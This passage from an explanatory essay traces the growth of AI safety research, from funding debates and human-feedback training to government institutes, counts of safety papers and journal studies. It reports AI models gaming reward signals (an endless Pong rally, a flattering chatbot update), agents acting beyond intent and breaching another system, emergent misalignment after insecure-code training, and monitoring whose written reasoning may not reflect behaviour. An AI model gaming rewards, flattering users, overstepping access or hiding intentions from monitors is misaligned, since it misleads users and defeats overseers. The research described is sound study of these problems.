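Brennan also thought that the disagreement was mostly about facts. Somebody who expects AI to cause human extinction within 30 years doesn't need a theory about trillions of future people to be alarmed, because the victims would include people alive today. This seems right, and it weakens the charge considerably. Where an idea came from may explain why certain people noticed it early, but it doesn't change a robot's incentive to disable its off switch.

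The accusation is stronger when applied to the field's choice of topics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 classified as safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. The method partly guarantees this result, because each paper could have only one main subject and research on discrimination counted as ethics. Silva argues that this boundary between ethics and safety is itself the problem, because it treats racism as a bias to correct and reserves "safety" for catastrophes.

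### Did the money come first?

Interest among leading AI researchers started to grow before the large donations from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Russell spoke to a full hall in Beijing in August 2013, and Selman attributed his colleagues' change of mind to advances in machine perception. But Tallinn and other early donors had already been funding the subject for years, and without them the researchers would have had no conference to attend and far less written work to discuss.

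The money did not produce a quick boom in papers. Silva defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that definition, safety made up 0.5% of papers (about 35) at the ten conferences in 2020, five years after Musk's gift, and 6.4% (about 1,290) in 2025. The delay doesn't refute the funding explanation, since we would expect a five-year wait if grants worked mainly by training doctoral students. The size of the rise is harder to explain by funding. If each 2025 paper had five authors, the 620 technical staff on McAleese's list would have had to co-author about ten papers each to account for them all. Many of the authors must have worked elsewhere, though some of those may have held grants.

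New organisations appeared before most of the papers. McAleese lists 16 technical groups founded up to 2020 and another 23 founded in 2021 and 2022. Nearly all of those 23 were founded before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain them. Organised funding probably explains many of them, although GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had already impressed people in the field.

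This growth continued after the Future Fund ended in November 2022. McAleese lists 10 technical groups founded in 2023 and 15 founded in 2024. Open Philanthropy was still making grants and funded some of them. ChatGPT, released less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, also gave many people who had never heard of the Future Fund a reason to take up AI safety.

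## How did large language models change the field's standing?

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 was very good at this but often not very useful. Someone who asked it for a short story about a bear might get a story or a list of other writing exercises, because such requests often appear in lists. GPT-3 also gave wrong answers, such as saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet when OpenAI's researchers asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at one.

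Safety researchers had spent years describing the gap between what designers train a machine to do and what they want from it, using vacuum robots and paperclips as examples. With large language models, paying customers were running into this gap, and a student with an internet connection could study it. People who worried about superintelligence developed the most successful remedy, which also made language models much easier to sell.

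### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but can't define, such as a good backflip. They linked this to the worries about misaligned goals in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their system ran three processes at once:

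1. A neural network controls a simulated robot and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. Its scores are the reward in the first process.

If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts the person's choice like this:

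P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Scores of 2 and 1 give a predicted 73% chance that the person will choose the first clip. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the first clip's score and raises the second's. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless click would not distort the scores.

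The reward model saves a lot of human labour. A program may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone could watch, but people had to judge less than 1% of what these programs did. On simulated robots, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the program the true score. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of *Qbert*. The labour for 5,000 comparisons cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

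The method could also fail when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program playing the table-tennis game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going forever, because the reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. New comparisons during training helped to prevent this, but they depend on a person noticing that something is wrong.

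Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years. Christiano and colleagues reduced the amount of human feedback required enough to make the approach practical for deep learning, and they acknowledged that the basic idea was not theirs.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to language. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. Christiano and Leike were among the co-authors. The team hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

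1. Contractors wrote good answers to customers' requests and to some requests of their own. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered another 31,000 requests. The reward model scored its answers, and training adjusted the model to get higher scores.

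Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the model should have used only the information it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

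InstructGPT's mistakes were informative too. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it gave a long explanation of why nobody could predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this hedging by telling contractors to reward humility. The reward model had apparently learned to favour hedged answers even when the question didn't call for them.

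Flattery can arise in the same way. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their approval may learn to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot within days because it made the chatbot excessively flattering. As in the endless *Pong* rally, the system did well on its training signal without doing what its designers wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged limits to what they had achieved. The model had learned the preferences of one particular group of contractors, who mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It also followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

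"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" described earlier alignment research as "rather abstract", citing theoretical work by MIRI's Nate Soares and colleagues as one example. Its approach let researchers change the training, measure the result and try again. The paper acknowledged that this did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Contractors can recognize a silly answer, but they may be unable to judge a plan that no human could have devised, a problem Yudkowsky raised in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky.

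### Did safety research speed up AI?

A method that gets a model to do what its user wants also makes it a better product. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, on their customers' tasks, feedback training improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger. They were pleased because companies might refuse to adopt a safety method with a high "alignment tax", meaning that it is expensive or makes the model perform worse. But anyone who thought advanced AI would be dangerous could see the result as bad news, because safety researchers had just made AI more profitable.

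This argument became heated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT. Christiano defended his work by arguing that researchers can't study a method's harder failures until somebody has built a basic version. In the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment and said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

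Christiano thought that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models already were. He believed that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that someone would eventually have developed the feedback method anyway. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while the critic's guess was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

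The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users and apparently lacked this kind of training. If it did lack the training, that would be good evidence that the training was commercially essential, but outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it. The chatbot also searched the web, where users could plant text to provoke it, so training was not the only possible reason it behaved differently from ChatGPT.

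Both estimates in weeks are little more than guesses. The critic was probably right that the work sped up AI somewhat, but the larger concern may be competition. If a popular product draws more companies into a race, each has less time for caution. Christiano's best point is that the knowledge was hard to avoid, since InstructGPT combined existing methods and cost little to train.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

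Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio played down the danger in the 2010s, but in 2023 both said publicly that they had been wrong about how soon it might arrive.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019 and understood the argument, but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them, and it seemed difficult to design safeguards for machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

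When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning. He estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He then read more about safety and decided that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". TIME reported that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

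Hinton changed his mind more abruptly. He left Google in May 2023 and told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* reported that he had thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and quoted him as adding, "Obviously, I no longer think that." AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* attributed the change to the new language models, especially GPT-4.

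One of his reasons was that computer hardware can run many copies of a model at once, and what one copy learns can be shared with the others immediately. A physicist, by contrast, has to teach quantum mechanics slowly, one student at a time. Bengio made the same comparison and put the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second.

Hinton's other reason was instrumental convergence, a much older argument that Omohundro and Bostrom had made. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton worried machines able to set their own subgoals would soon find that more control is "a very good subgoal".

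Bengio's account largely supports the view that technology persuaded these researchers where argument had failed, but it also shows that the older arguments mattered. He had known them for years and carried on with his work until ChatGPT appeared, mostly because he thought the risks were far off. ChatGPT changed how soon he expected them, and he might have seen it as only a surprisingly good chatbot if he hadn't already known the arguments.

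Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had the same evidence and remained unconvinced. Bengio suspected that psychology played a part in such disagreements, because researchers find it painful to accept that their life's work may do harm. This might explain why an argument alone had not moved him, but it doesn't show who is right.

The early arguments for AI safety had already convinced some of the people who developed large language models. Christiano had been working on alignment before he helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. Some of the evidence that changed Bengio's mind therefore came from their work.

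### From a one-sentence statement to government institutes

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research, field-building and advocacy, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

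The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 had not mentioned extinction, but many of the field's best-known scientists were now willing to sign a statement that did. The statement was one sentence long and did not commit them to a probability, a date or a policy.

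LeCun did not sign, as IT Brew (2023) noted, and neither did Meta's leaders. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors how powerful it is. This suspicion is reasonable for executives who kept building the systems they warned about, but it poorly explains why Hinton, who had just left Google, and the many professors with nothing to sell also signed.

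Governments took up the subject within months. On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including through problems of control and "alignment with human intent". It also covered bias, privacy and disinformation, so countries could endorse it without agreeing on which danger mattered most.

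Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". She quoted Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, and promised to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the "scientific and empirical".

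Loss of control was one of the institute's four priorities for testing, alongside misuse, harm to society and the strength of safeguards. Its staff would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to people's attempts to intervene. The institute could not regulate companies and did not intend to certify any model as safe. The government also asked Bengio to chair an international report on the science.

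According to the OECD, the British institute was the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, reflecting a wider mandate that included AI-enabled cyberattacks. The institutes gave researchers public-sector jobs studying whether advanced AI could escape control, a question hardly any government had asked in 2009. Safety papers also multiplied at the main conferences after 2023.

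### Misbehaving agents and a pause in training

By 2026 companies were running models as agents, which use software tools and work on a task for hours or days with little supervision. That July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that the company had tested among its own staff. The model's persistence helped it with hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI's existing tests had missed some of these failures, so the company suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned.

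Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their models that summer, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A model that Meta was developing got into another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its internet access. Members of Congress responded by stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

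On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff gathered more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI's reasons were an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its next model might reach the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules.

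OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, along the lines that Selman had suggested in Puerto Rico:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, other AI systems examine its actions and its written reasoning.
3. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

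OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Fortune (2026) pointed out a weakness in the method, which is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

A company that delays its largest training run loses time in a competitive market, so OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on a letter. Problems with existing models prompted it, and people could take those seriously without believing in superintelligence. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting safety rules that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models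 were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company stopped developing more capable models.

In September OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own AI research, a partial version of the loop that Good imagined in 1965. At the same time, Pachocki set out the growing dangers and hoped that the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

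## How much AI safety research is published now, and who writes it?

OpenAI and Anthropic found many of these problems in their own models, but they write only a small part of the published research on them. The AI Safety Research Tracker team counted 2,328 safety papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. OpenAI staff helped write 74 of them, and Anthropic staff helped write 51. About 1,700 had no visible link to any of the safety organisations or donors the team looked for.

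### Three counts

The Tracker team published its count in July 2026. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The four classes were AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

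Silva's count, from November 2026, covers the same three conferences plus AAAI's, three conferences on language processing and three on AI ethics. It uses similar classes and a model from the same DeepSeek family, but it works in two stages. The model first kept every paper that might be about safety, 3,172 in all. It then followed much longer instructions and dropped papers that treat safety as a side note, which left 2,182.

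Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) searched much more widely, covering journals and conferences in every field. It estimated that about 45,000 articles with English titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2023 concerned AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines the subject as research on making AI systems do their job with "minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues, to predict those labels, and trained a classifier on a larger set that the rules had labelled.

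| | Tracker | Silva | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 3 machine-learning conferences | 10 conferences | Articles in English from all fields |
| Years | 2019–2026 | 2020–2025 | 2018–2023 |
| What counts as safety | Misalignment and risks from highly capable AI | Much the same | Also robustness, explainability and bias in any AI system |
| Safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 | About 45,000 |
| Share of all papers | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 | About 2% over the whole period |

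### Why the totals differ

Most of the gap between ETO and the other two comes from what they count. Suppose researchers find a way to show doctors which part of a scan a tumour-spotting program relied on. ETO would count their article as AI safety, but Silva would class it as reliability because the program does one narrow job and could not escape human control. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* identifies prominent clusters of safety research on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias, but most of this work has little to do with superintelligence.

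An older count shows how much a broad definition can include. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, searched the Scopus database for phrases related to explainability, fairness, privacy and other topics. They found strong growth from 2015, driven mainly by explainability. More than 900 of the papers they counted had the keyword "fuzzy systems", which refers to a technique much older than deep learning. For 2019, the last year they covered, the Tracker found nine safety papers at the three conferences.

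Conference counts also miss much safety research under any definition. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, many more than the Tracker found for roughly the same years. To build it, a newcomer to the field had Anthropic's Claude find about 350 safety papers, collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it was confident were about safety. The database includes preprints but still misses most blog posts.

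Two studies can even reach similar totals by counting different papers. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for keywords, then used a language model to pick out the relevant ones. It found that 2,874 papers, or 2.8% of the total, matched only safety keywords, compared with 3.1% for Silva. But when Silva looked up 1,882 papers that the other study had called safety, the DeepSeek model had classed only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, explainability and software verification as safety. The two studies agreed much better on ethics, where the corresponding figure was 81%.

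### How fast the field grew

The Tracker's figures for each year are:

| Year | Safety papers | All papers at the three conferences | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

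The number of safety papers accepted at the conferences grew 111-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026. The total number of accepted papers grew 4.4-fold, from 2,701 to 11,979, so safety's share grew about 25-fold. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

The 25-fold figure is sensitive to small changes because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the model missed three safety papers that year, the rise in share would be 19-fold. Measured from 2020, it is 12-fold. The rise of eight percentage points in safety's share is a more reliable figure.

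The sharpest increase came between 2023 and 2024. The Tracker's count rose from 101 to 370 papers, and Silva's rose from 160 to 580, or from 1.5% to 4.0% of all papers. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, 10 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Few of the 2023 papers could have been a response to ChatGPT. The deadline for ICLR 2023 fell two months before the release, and the deadline for ICML 2023 fell two months after. The share has since risen by about two percentage points a year.

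Growth looks much slower under ETO's definition. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. Safety articles roughly quadrupled over the same period, so their share of AI research at most about doubled. Most of these years came before the sharp rise at the conferences, but the comparison suggests that research on making ordinary AI systems reliable had been growing steadily. The narrower subject was tiny until 2023 and then grew very quickly.

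### Could the classifiers have produced the growth?

The Tracker's language model sorts papers from their abstracts and will make mistakes, but most kinds of mistake could not have produced this growth. For example, if the model misses one safety paper in five every year, all the counts are 20% too low but the growth rate is unaffected.

False positives could distort the count more because papers on other subjects are so much more common. If the model had wrongly labelled 1% of those papers as safety, it would have found about 27 safety papers in 2019, but it found only nine. Even if all nine were mistakes, the same error rate would account for only about 40 of the 999 safety papers it found in 2026.

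The growth could be misleading only if the model's errors changed over time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which push labels in one direction and can distort a result even when overall accuracy is high. One test is whether the errors cluster in particular years. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) applied this test in a study of how English speakers have used the verb "consider" since the 1820s, and found errors scattered across the decades. If authors have started to use the word "safety" more freely, errors about safety papers would cluster in the most recent years.

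ETO's method may have produced a little of the growth it reports. ETO based its labelling rules partly on an article's year of publication. If those rules were more likely to label recent articles as safety research, the classifier may have learned to do the same.

Silva's definition has a similar effect, but deliberately. Silva classifies papers on fooling image classifiers as reliability research and papers on fooling large language models as safety research. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to language models in 2023 would therefore have entered the count without changing fields. The rule is reasonable, because a tricked chatbot can do far more harm than an image classifier that mislabels an animal. But it means some of the growth reflects machine learning's general move to language models.

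*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that a study's results can also depend on which language model labelled the data, because models make different errors. The Tracker and Silva report nearly identical shares for 2023, 2024 and 2025. This agreement supports the figures less strongly than it appears to, because the two studies used closely related models and about 59% of Silva's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences.

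Silva therefore repeated the classification on a sample of papers with Google's Gemma. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that subject was more than a side note. One of the study's authors then judged the cases where they disagreed. On the first question, the author sided with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, all of them papers that DeepSeek had wrongly included. On the second, the author sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34. These checks are better than most, but they would miss any paper that both models got wrong.

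They also leave open how strict to be. Silva reports that without the second stage, safety's share would be about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year, and concludes that the trend does not depend on the cut-off. That is true of the rise in percentage points, but not of the proportional rise. Adding 1.5 points to both ends turns a 13-fold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold one, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

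Finally, a total can be correct even when many of the individual labels are wrong. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested a language model called Zephyr on tweets, 43% of which were hateful. Zephyr's estimate was exactly 43%, but in every 1,000 tweets it missed about 136 of the 430 hateful ones and flagged about 136 of the 570 harmless ones. Errors like these would matter little for counting safety papers but a lot for working out who wrote them.

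### Who writes the papers

The Tracker team searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. Papers with a link account for 145 of the 945 extra papers, or about 15% of the growth.

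The Tracker's totals imply that the share of safety papers with a link fell suddenly, from about a third across 2019 to 2025 to 16% in 2026. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, so the drop may turn out smaller once the year is complete.

These figures are a lower bound on links because the search covered only organisations on the list and only the first part of the acknowledgements. It could have missed a mentor from a safety organisation who was thanked in an appendix, for example. The team estimates that the search missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure from 150 to about 167, but more than four-fifths of the papers would still have no link.

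Indirect influence is much harder to measure. A doctoral student might have taken an online safety course, work for a professor whose first safety grant ran out years ago, and study a training method that Christiano helped invent. None of this would show up in the student's paper. And a paper that thanks a donor might have been written without the donor's money. So the 15% doesn't measure how much of the growth is due to safety organisations and their donors.

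The research also comes from beyond the early circle and its funders. When the team credited each paper to the organisation that led it, the fellowship programme MATS had the most, with 48, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila is the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and most of its research has nothing to do with safety. The team acknowledges that its method favoured universities and fellowships. DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 papers, more than staff at any other company.

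Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other donor. They thanked the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Still, 120 papers is only about 5% of the total, a surprisingly small share for the field's dominant private funder. Much of its money went to groups that publish little at these conferences, or to training people who later published under another employer's name.

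The boundary between safety organisations and other research groups is unclear. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists as safety organisations several groups that professors run inside ordinary computer science departments, such as He He's at New York University and Sharon Li's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A different list could leave these groups out, and their students' papers would then count as coming from outside the field.

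ETO is the best source on where authors work, though its figures rely on a broad definition of AI safety research. Its newer data cover 2019 to 2024 and imply a total of about 56,000 articles. ETO found American authors on 21% of them and Chinese authors on 12%, with Germany, Britain and India next. Among the most cited articles, the American share was 30% and the Chinese share 16%. China is catching up in volume, as its output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%.

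The most productive institutions were Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles, Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Together they contributed to only about 3% of all articles. ETO's earlier figures put American authors' share at 30% for 2018 to 2023. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition also uses more accurate data on authors' affiliations, so the lower share it gives does not show a sudden decline.

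### What the papers are about

The Tracker and Silva divided their safety papers into similar subjects. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find how it can go wrong, and adversarial robustness is about withstanding such attacks. The table combines the two because they overlap so much.

| Subject | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
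| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 584 (25%) | 549 (25%) |
| Alignment training, such as learning from human feedback | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Safeguards, such as filters for harmful requests | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 (2%) | 11 (1%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2%) | 18 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
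| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control, or limiting the harm a hostile AI could do | 9 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| Everything else | 89 (4%) | 155 (7%) |

The two counts divide the papers in the combined row differently. The Tracker's model split them almost evenly between red-teaming and robustness, while Silva's put more than three-quarters under red-teaming. The counts also differ on the early years. The Tracker team found that adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, while Silva found that more than half of the 2020 papers were about understanding how models work. Both based their 2020 figures on a few dozen papers, so a handful of borderline cases was enough to change the order.

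The counts are more reliable for recent years, when there were far more papers. In Silva's data, the share of papers about attacking models, defending them, training them to behave and testing them for dangers rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Silva writes that agent foundations, the kind of work MIRI did in its mathematical period, "almost disappeared", because its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. But the number of agent foundations papers went from six to about eight, so its share fell because the rest of the field grew.

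A small number of conference papers on a subject doesn't always mean that few people work on it. The Tracker found nine papers on control in eight years, but McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists ten staff who specialise in it at one organisation, Redwood Research.

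## Which journals publish AI safety research, and what do they accept?

The Tracker and Silva counted only conference papers, not journal articles. Journals such as *Science* and *Nature* may well reach biologists and civil servants who have never heard of NeurIPS. Since 2024, *Science* has published a call to prepare for losing control of AI, *Nature* an experiment in which models began to behave maliciously, and *Philosophical Studies* has devoted an issue to AI safety.

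### A call for action in *Science*

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that companies were building systems to pursue goals on their own, and that nobody knew how to reliably control them. They posted a version online in October 2023, and *Science* published the article on 20 May 2024. Governments met in Seoul for an AI safety summit the next day, as Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) noted. The article's 25 authors included Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several researchers based in China.

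Part of the argument, familiar from Bostrom, is that a system with the wrong goal might acquire money and allies, or copy itself to other computers so that nobody could switch it off. People could also lose control without any scheming by the machine. A bank that pays staff to check every decision its AI makes has higher costs than a bank that doesn't, so competition may push companies, governments and armies to hand over more and more decisions to AI.

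Bengio and colleagues wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted developers to make a "safety case" for their most powerful systems, as aircraft manufacturers do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptably low. They put the burden of proof on developers because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. For example, a model that fails a hacking test may pass it once someone gives it better tools.

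*Science* ran the article as a Policy Forum, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. It reports no new experiment and gives no calculation for its figure of one third. It cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, but that estimate counts papers, not money. The article's influence comes more from who signed it and its specific proposals than from new evidence. One author complained in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies.

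### An experiment in *Nature*

In January 2026 *Nature* published a study by Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and his colleagues. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and trained it further on 6,000 artificial programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. They then asked it questions that had nothing to do with programming. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* gives the main results:

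- The original model hardly ever wrote insecure code. After the extra training, it did so more than 80% of the time.
- The original model gave no misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. The retrained model gave them about 20% of the time.

The team asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what it would suggest to someone who was bored. They asked each question hundreds or thousands of times, according to Infobae's *Una IA desarrolla malas conductas* (2026). The retrained model recommended a contract killer to a user who was tired of her husband, and told a bored user to try old medicines from the bathroom cabinet. Nobody had tricked it into these answers or trained it to give them. Betley and his colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

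The comparison with the original model is the strongest part of the study, because the two versions differed only in the extra training. The 20% figure is less informative because it depends on which questions the team asked, so it isn't an estimate of how often such a model would give dangerous advice in everyday use. The model wrote that humans should be enslaved, but the study doesn't show that it wanted to enslave anyone.

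The effect was stronger in a newer model. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reported a rate of 50% for GPT-4.1 and quoted Betley's explanation that more powerful models generalise better. Like a weak model, a strong one learns to write bad code, but it may also learn what bad code has in common with bad advice. The researchers thought the training reinforced bad behaviour in general, but they could not say exactly how the behaviour spread.

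This suited a general science journal because the result is surprising and a reader needs no background in machine learning to follow the experiment. The result also matters to the many companies that retrain models for their own purposes. In a commentary in *Nature*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared the situation to the early study of animal behaviour, when scientists who watched animals only in laboratories missed important things. That July, Ding Xiao, a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology, explained the result to readers of the *People's Daily* in *人工智能学会“使坏”，我们怎么办？* ("AI has learned to misbehave, what should we do?", 2026).

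*The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* (Hughes, 2026) describes a study in which models passed on traits, from a fondness for owls to violent tendencies, through training data that contained no references to violence.

### The *Philosophical Studies* issue

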